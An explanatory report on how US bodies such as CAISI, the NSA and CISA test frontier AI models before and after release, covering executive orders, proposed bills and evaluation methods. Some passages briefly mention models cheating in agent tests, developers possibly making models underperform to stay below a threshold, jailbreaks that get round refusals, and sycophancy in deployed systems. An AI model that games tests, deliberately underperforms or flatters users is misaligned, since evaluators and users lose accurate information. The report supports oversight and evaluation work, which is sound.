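# Government testing of frontier AI models before release and assessment of AI systems in use: who does what, and how the findings connect

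## The two stages of assessment and the bodies that carry them out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In the United States, a small government office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some frontier models before the public can use them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It works under voluntary agreements with developers, the companies that train the models, and mainly tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Once a model is on the market, others do most of the checking. The developer watches how customers use and misuse it, businesses that build products on it check those products, and a government body occasionally tests the model itself.

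The two stages are usually called pre-deployment testing and post-deployment assessment. A model may already have been in use for weeks by its release day, so that date does not clearly separate them.

### From training to other companies' products

Researchers developing a new model test intermediate versions during training to learn what the model can do and whether it behaves as they intend. Six technology companies promised controls of this kind in a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord covers both training and deployment and also calls for outside assessments.

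Then the developer's own staff start using the model to write software or run experiments, while outsiders still have no access. Around this time the developer may also give the model to CAISI for testing, often with its protections against misuse reduced or removed. In May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. That total may include evaluations done after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tests models before release.

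In the next stage, limited release, the developer gives a few outside organisations access to the model, perhaps security firms or companies that run power grids, so that they can fix their own vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tool. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capability for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".

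After general release, anyone can sign up, and the developer begins to see how large numbers of people use the model. Finally, a bank might build the model into a customer assistant with access to account records, an assistant that nobody who tested the model before release has seen. The bank is then a deployer, which is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations.

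| Stage | Who uses the model | Assessment at this stage | Open to the public? | In working operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody, outside experiments | Developer tests intermediate versions | No | No |
| Internal use | Developer's staff | Developer tests and keeps logs; CAISI may test | No | Yes, once staff rely on it |
| Limited release | Selected partners | Developer monitors; partners report problems; government tests may continue | No | Yes |
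| General release | Anyone who signs up | Developer monitors; government bodies may test again | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies' products | Customers and staff of deployers | Deployer checks its product; developer monitors its own service | Yes | Yes, from each product's own start |

The last two columns differ in the middle of the table, and official documents disagree on which of them marks deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by CAISI as NIST AI 800-4, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system is in "at least partial working operation" in production or application. On a plain reading, that includes a developer's engineers using an unreleased model for their daily work. Two months later, when NIST announced the testing agreements, it contrasted post-deployment assessment with the evaluation of models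 "before they are publicly available". The same model can therefore be in its post-deployment period under the March definition and still be a candidate for a pre-deployment test under the May one.

A model can be in use before its public release. If employees are using an unreleased model and it damages their company's systems, a monitoring plan that begins on launch day will miss the incident. Use can also begin long after release. If a hospital first connects a model to patient records a year after the model became public, the post-deployment period for that hospital's system starts with that connection. The most workable convention is to reserve "pre-deployment test" for a structured evaluation before the developer releases a model to outside users, and to remember that somebody may already be using it.

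Rao and colleagues also define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'". The term would be clearer if it were kept for repeated or continuous collection and review of evidence. A single government test of a released model would then count as post-deployment assessment but not as monitoring. Their definition, which has no legal force, covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider questions such as effects on the economy. They drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and aimed to give a young field shared terms, including six categories of monitoring, and a list of unsolved problems.

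### Models and systems

Their definition covers AI systems, whereas the testing agreements cover models. A model is the trained program that takes in text or other data and produces a response. An AI system is the model in use, together with the instructions, tools, filters, software and people around it. The bank's assistant is a system that contains the same model as many other products, but its instructions, its access to accounts and the clerk who reviews its decisions are the bank's own.

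Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting (how the user words the request), connected tools and other downstream software. A model that can only describe a flaw in a computer network may be able to exploit it once somebody gives it a command line and lets it try repeatedly. Rao and colleagues add that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the most common way of evaluating AI, do not currently measure some cases that arise when companies embed models in larger systems and workflows.

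Testers, like monitors, examine models as part of a system. To find out whether a model can break into a network, evaluators have to build a system of their own by connecting the model to a network, choosing its tools and writing its instructions. Their result holds for that system and gives only indirect evidence about the bank's.

### Capability, safeguard and harm

A capability is something a model can do. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from misusing the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a rule for closing suspicious accounts. A harm is actual damage, such as a clinic losing its records. The AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, studies capabilities and safeguards as separate research questions: how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks, and how well current protections prevent misuse.

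Tests of a model's capability, tests of its safeguards and investigations of its use after release can produce very different findings. In an invented example, evaluators measure capability by switching off a model's safeguards and asking it to break into ten practice networks. It gets into seven. A second team sends 200 disguised requests for the same kind of help to the version customers will get, which has its safeguards on. Four requests get a useful answer, so the safeguards have a failure rate of 2% in this test. Six months after release, investigators find that criminals used the model in an attack on one clinic.

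The second team cannot learn from the seven networks how often the model will refuse. The 2% does not predict harm either, because harm depends on how many people try and how hard. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers close accounts, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The clinic case is weak evidence about the model's capability, because the criminals may have used it only to write a convincing email, and other victims may never have noticed.

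A model can also cause harm without having a dangerous capability. For example, a model that fails at all ten practice networks could still give a patient the wrong dose. Rao and colleagues list invented facts, false claims and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) among the problems people have reported in deployed systems.

### CAISI

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it in November 2023 as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Its original remit was to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for AI safety and testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study emerging risks and address known impacts. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional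 Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the institute continued to operate.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, but the statement lists no power to block a release. CAISI also helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against what the department considers burdensome regulation abroad.

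At the time, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as more or less the same. That seems right for testing, but the rest of the remit changed. It no longer covered the authentication of AI-generated content, and it now included competition with foreign developers.

The body received its third name after an order of September 29, 2026, which replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains. By late November the body's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carried the new name and a mandate almost identical to that of June 2025, except that it uses "SI" instead of "AI" and no longer names one NIST laboratory. Most documents about the testing still use the name CAISI.

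CAISI is small and, as of November 2026, unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported on November 8 in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director lost the job within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, it added that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

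### The other bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for signals intelligence and cyber operations, handles much of the classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. It is unclear how much the agency has tested. In August 2026, an NSA official would not tell Defense One (2026) whether any developer had given it access to an unreleased system.

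The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of essential services defend their own. It helps design the tests under the order, but its larger task there is to get defensive tools, and where appropriate the covered models, to users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who can take part in CAISI's evaluations. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as the sources of the taskforce's experts.

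Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading models both before and after release. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its research extends beyond the three American priorities to whether systems behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them and how they might sway users' opinions.

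Developers and deployers do most of the assessment after release, and each has information the other lacks. A developer can look across the traffic on its own service and notice when many accounts use the same trick, but it may not know how the answers were used. A deployer knows what its product is for and hears from the people the product affects, but it usually can't inspect the model or see the problems other customers have. One company can be both, as when a developer sells its own chatbot.

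### Why cyber, biological and chemical risks

The official explanation is short. In its 2025 statement, the Department of Commerce tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" allows for other risks. "Demonstrable" presumably separates these dangers from more disputed ones, though the department doesn't say what would count as a demonstration.

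The choice was partly political. In the same statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and a short list of weapons-related dangers conflicts less with that complaint than a general safety remit would. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider federal shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards security. Britain made a similar move when it renamed its institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, linked the new name to serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse.

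Practical reasons probably matter as well, although they aren't stated in the American documents. A single success in one of these fields could hurt a great many people, so waiting for evidence of harm would be reckless. Evaluators can set tasks in advance and have specialists mark the results. Much of the knowledge this requires is secret and held by the agencies that supply the taskforce. Harms such as unfair loan decisions or bad medical advice, by contrast, depend on who uses a system and for what, and they tend to appear after release as many small injuries.

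Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration's treatment of model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Federal coverage is also uneven within the three fields. Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by cyber capability alone, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Testing it for biological risk would fall to CAISI, on whatever terms its developer had agreed to.

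## How the US government gets access to models before release

No federal law requires a developer to show the government a model before release. CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary route for models with advanced cyber capability and gave the NSA the deciding role in it.

### The agreements with developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. They promised access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and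 Lutnick's instructions to CAISI. NIST didn't name those partnerships, but it probably meant the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover five developers, not including Meta.

Developers give CAISI their models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which evaluators need when a task draws on secret knowledge of weapons or network vulnerabilities.

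The developer then learns of problems that it can choose to fix. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". The government learns what the newest models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones.

The agreements announced in May also cover post-deployment assessment, so CAISI can keep testing a model after its release. NIST mentions this only briefly and doesn't explain what developers supply at that stage. CAISI could repeat its tests if it had access to the model, but it would need the developer's records to see what customers had done with it.

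In its announcement, NIST also doesn't disclose how long before release CAISI gets a model, who picks the models, or whether a developer can object to the publication of a result. Nor does it explain what happens if CAISI finds something alarming and the developer wants to release the model anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

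The White House told CAISI to take down the announcement of the agreements while work on the executive order continued, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story of June 2026, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By then NIST had also e-mailed the news as a bulletin. The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with CAISI's work said in July that it was testing frontier models as before, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

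NIST's total of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret. It may mix tests done before and after release, and it may count one model several times, for instance once for cyber and once for biology. NIST doesn't break the total down by developer or risk, or say how often CAISI found a problem or a developer changed anything as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations cover most of the important releases or only a few.

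### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump signed the order four weeks after the May announcement. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the new arrangement. The order includes the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies they had to consult, through NIST's director, and doesn't mention CAISI.

These agencies had to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold for covered frontier models. Before deciding which models qualify, the NSA's director consults the head of CISA, the president's science and technology assistant, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that a developer may not know beforehand whether its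 model will cross the threshold. The public also loses the usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

The agencies' other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the partners who will get it early. The access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and precautions against leaks by insiders.

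Somebody has to run the benchmark on a model before the NSA's director can decide whether the model is covered, so the government probably needs some access before the formal access begins. The order's protections apply only to access to covered models, and the order does not specify whether time spent on the benchmark counts towards the 30-day limit. The unpublished framework may settle both points.

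The order provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly describe this as a period before public release, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and articles by several other journalists. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to security firms on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the order, government access could start on September 1, two and a half months before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, access could not start until October 16, two weeks after the security firms received the model.

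The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days of access would still comply with the order.

Section 3 ends with a clause specifying that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. The same month, June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. OpenAI then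 limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration, and launched it on July 9.

Participation in the framework is legally voluntary, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for weeks may not feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray had predicted in its note on the order that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet.

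### Biology and chemistry

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so CAISI's agreements appear to be the only announced federal route for pre-release testing of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Under those agreements, no official is responsible for deciding when a model is too capable, and the government has published no threshold.

The difference may have a practical reason. A bank or power company with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair many of its own within weeks. Early access to a model that gives expert help with a pathogen helps defenders much less, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. The order's trusted-partner scheme was clearly designed for the cyber problem. That is not a reason to test less for biological risks, because if early access does little for defenders, it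 matters more that the developer's safeguards work on the day of release.

CAISI's role in this work looks insecure. The Wall Street Journal reported that a national security memorandum from early June named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out. The NSA has expertise in communications and computers, but the government's biologists and weapons chemists work elsewhere, some of them in agencies that belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. If CAISI lost its role, another body would have to convene the taskforce, and no published document names a successor.

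### What happened after the order

About a week after the signing, Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross to gain control, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

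This tension existed before the order. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office was discussing a plan to have the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use.

The reason given for the center's silence should have stopped applying in August. On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Yet on November 8 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Anyone can check that no reports are appearing, but the claims about who gave the instruction, and why, come from anonymous sources.

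The administration kept the framework private as well. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would get the details. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, came to Washington for a briefing that day. Forlini describes the document they saw as a "current draft", so it is unclear how final the completed framework was. As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

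Outsiders therefore don't know who qualifies as a trusted partner, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models before release. If it qualifies, the order's wording lets American agencies get a covered model first, and the institute might wait up to 30 days for access. If it doesn't, developers could presumably still give it access under their own arrangements with Britain, since the order doesn't forbid that.

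CAISI has few resources for the work it retains. Transformer estimated in July that its budget was a little over a sixth of the British institute's, while the Associated Press put it at an eighth. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director within days in April, and some officials linked his removal to the administration's dispute with the company.

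The center reports informally to a White House office that the Associated Press did not name. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and people outside the government who rely on the center's tests would be worse off if it gained funding but lost some of its freedom to report bad news.

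On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The announcement did not give the force a testing role.

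### Bills for mandatory testing

Several proposals in Congress would replace the voluntary system, though none had become law by mid-November 2026. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The requirement would apply again if a developer substantially modified a model and wanted to redeploy it.

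Anthropic has been offering lawmakers its own draft proposal, according to a Politico story cited by CNA. Developers would have to test their models and submit to periodic checks by independent evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with damage above $1 billion. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, which would have made June's export controls much harder to impose.

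| Arrangement | Who tests | Risks | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with TRAINS agencies | Mainly cyber, biological, chemical | No such power announced |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; NSA director decides which models are covered | Cyber | Not under this order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
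| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and registered independent evaluators | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes, by order of a judge |

Two other proposals differ more from the NSA's model or are less settled. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) has been before the House since the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

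### Who should do the testing

Gottheimer defends the security agencies' role on practical grounds. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, although they aren't explicit in the order. Attackers could learn from a published set of hacking tasks, and developers could train their models to do well on it, or to do badly if they wanted to stay below the threshold.

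None of this is a reason to keep the rules for taking part secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to do so "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

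The security agencies can publish findings when they want to. On December 2 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on discoveries by AI companies that weaken some current cryptography. The agencies judged that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and did not disclose which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Withholding this protects the vulnerable systems, but it also prevents readers from checking the agencies' judgement.

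Before June, CAISI, a civilian body, shared its findings with the public and with other researchers, who could check them for mistakes. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars and shares the data. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed report on a model's hacking skill might help a hacker, while crash data don't help anyone cause a crash. Even so, CAISI could publish its overall scores and an outline of its methods without publishing the tasks.

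OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer praised the center's testing. His praise is informed, but OpenAI also benefits from an expert tester that cannot stop a launch. A stronger objection to relying on CAISI is that its findings seem to have changed little. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer concludes that those tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer also found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form. CAISI clearly lacks authority, though, since no agency or company has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer.

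David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency was in charge. The order addresses this concern by making access voluntary and setting a 30-day limit. The American AI Security Act is compulsory, but it would let a developer go ahead if the government didn't finish its review on time.

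Five Democratic senators argued in August that unpredictability is the bigger problem. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, they warned that customers who fear losing an American model overnight may turn to Chinese ones, and they asked for a public process set out in law. Their argument is partly supported by what happened in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access for nearly three weeks to models already on the market. A known period of testing before launch would probably have hurt them less. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that the review may be too short to find the risks.

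Outside organisations could do some of the testing. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation. NIST's announcement contains no commitment this specific for CAISI. Six companies that signed the September accord also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a developer that chooses its own examiners can limit their access or drop them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role would remain for government testing if the largest companies were hiring evaluators themselves.

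The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using assessors who don't depend on developers for money or goodwill. It objects that, under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

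An extra assessor takes time and money, but the federation replies that the cost is manageable because these centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. Those contracts solve the clearance problem Gottheimer raises, but they weaken the centers' claim to independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that found the agency had misjudged a model would have to contradict one of its own customers.

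## How a model is tested before release

Once evaluators have a model, they must turn a general worry, such as that it could help someone break into a power company, into something they can measure. The most detailed public accounts of how government evaluators do this date from late 2024, when CAISI, then called US AISI, was running joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models are obsolete, but later tests follow much the same steps.

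CAISI has explained its methods only in pieces since then. The fullest recent account is the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that was already public. The assessment is dated July 8, about a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so publication didn't stop completely.

In January 2026 CAISI had also asked for comments on draft guidance for tests that a computer runs and marks by itself. CAISI acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July. The document left out attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also left out tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their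 own, and referred readers to other guides for those. Both kinds of test matter a great deal for cyber risk.

### Turning a threat into tasks

Evaluators start with a scenario that sets out who might misuse the model, what that person wants to achieve, and which part of the work the model could take over. In 2024, UK AISI divided the work of a cyberattack into nine kinds of skill, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and planning a long operation. It rated each task by who could normally do it, from a software engineer with no security training up to a well-resourced state.

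The results cover only what evaluators choose to test at this stage. In the o1 test, UK AISI's automated tasks didn't cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure. Only two tasks needed expert-level skill, and none needed state-level skill. Scores on these tasks therefore couldn't show whether o1 would have been useful to a foreign intelligence service.

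A task also needs an answer that a computer can check. Most cyber tests use the format of capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. UK AISI's 2024 set had 15 public competition tasks, which came with records of how human contestants performed, and 32 tasks that specialists had written privately. The private tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data.

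Biological capabilities are harder to test, because evaluators cannot responsibly ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen. US AISI instead used multiple-choice questions about ordinary research tasks, such as reading DNA sequences or working out why an experiment had failed. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both need these skills, so a high score is a reason to investigate further. US AISI did not test what the models knew about biological weapons.

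### Choosing a baseline

Evaluators compare a score such as 36% with the performance of people, earlier models, or both, because the score means little on its own.

For the biology questions, US AISI had scores from PhD-level experts. Unlike the models, the experts could skip questions, so US AISI credited them with the success rate of a random guess on each question they skipped. For its own cyber tests, it looked at how long the first competition team to solve each challenge had taken.

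UK AISI has since made time its main measure for one set of cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long an expert would need for each task. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It can then describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are similar to those in the set.

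Testers compare a new model with earlier ones to judge how much danger its release would add. In 2024 the institutes compared the new Claude with GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which the public had already used for months. If a new model does no better than those, its release probably adds little danger. But each model can be slightly better than the last, and these small gains may add up to a large change that no single comparison would reveal.

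### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. In the 2024 tests, evaluators did this mainly by building an agent around the model. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated practice environment and sent back the result. These steps repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

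Evaluators first tried the agent on a separate set of practice tasks and read the records for signs that something other than ability was holding the model back. The early version of o1 they received often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. After a full run they found more problems, fixed what they could and ran everything again. Without these fixes, the scores would partly have reflected o1's trouble with formatting. The evaluators still warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

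Small changes in how a model is tested can greatly affect its score. When US AISI gave the new Claude a programming tool for questions about DNA and protein sequences, its score rose from well below the human experts' to slightly above it. The same tool had no clear effect on questions about cloning. Two years later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt its developer recommended.

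Test results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) evaluators let a model process on a task. UK AISI caps its timed cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do. In 2024 both institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and a criminal with a valuable target could easily spend more.

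A real attacker might also know enough to help the model past a difficult step. When Claude got stuck on three tasks, UK AISI gave it hints or corrections to find out how little help it needed to succeed. Automated scores don't measure this partial usefulness, because a model that completes nine-tenths of an attack gets no credit in most capture-the-flag tests.

For these reasons, a capability score is better read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

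### Scoring the attempts

Models give different answers on different tries, so evaluators run each task several times. The simplest score, Pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in ten attempts. On 40 competition challenges, o1 had a Pass@1 of 34.5% and a Pass@10 of 45%.

The right measure depends on the scenario. Pass@10 is the better guide for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program at home, who can try ten times and needs only one success. Pass@1 is more realistic for an intruder inside a bank's network, because one mistake may lead to discovery.

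Scores are unstable when the task set is small. UK AISI reported a Pass@10 of 36% for the new Claude on apprentice-level cyber tasks in its November report and 46% in its December one. The set had 14 tasks in November and 13 in December, so the scores are consistent with the model solving five tasks and then six.

Automatic marking can also go wrong. In 2024 UK AISI found that its agent sometimes got the flag but submitted it in the wrong format, and counted those answers as correct by hand. A more worrying error is giving a model credit when it has cheated. According to a NIST list of its research posts, CAISI published a write-up in December on how models can cheat in agent tests, and on AI tools that search test records for cheating. In the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and CISA read the records alongside US AISI staff, and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the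 model was strong or weak.

CAISI now combines results from many benchmarks with a method borrowed from school examinations, called item response theory. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI then finds the capability and difficulty values that best explain all the results at once. On its published charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all been given the same tests. But it reduces ability to a single number, so a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task would not stand out. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate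 it.

### Testing with safeguards off and on

Evaluators test capability with as few safeguards as possible, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The results suggest what might happen if the safeguards later failed. Safeguards can fail because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and someone who stole the model could remove its protections.

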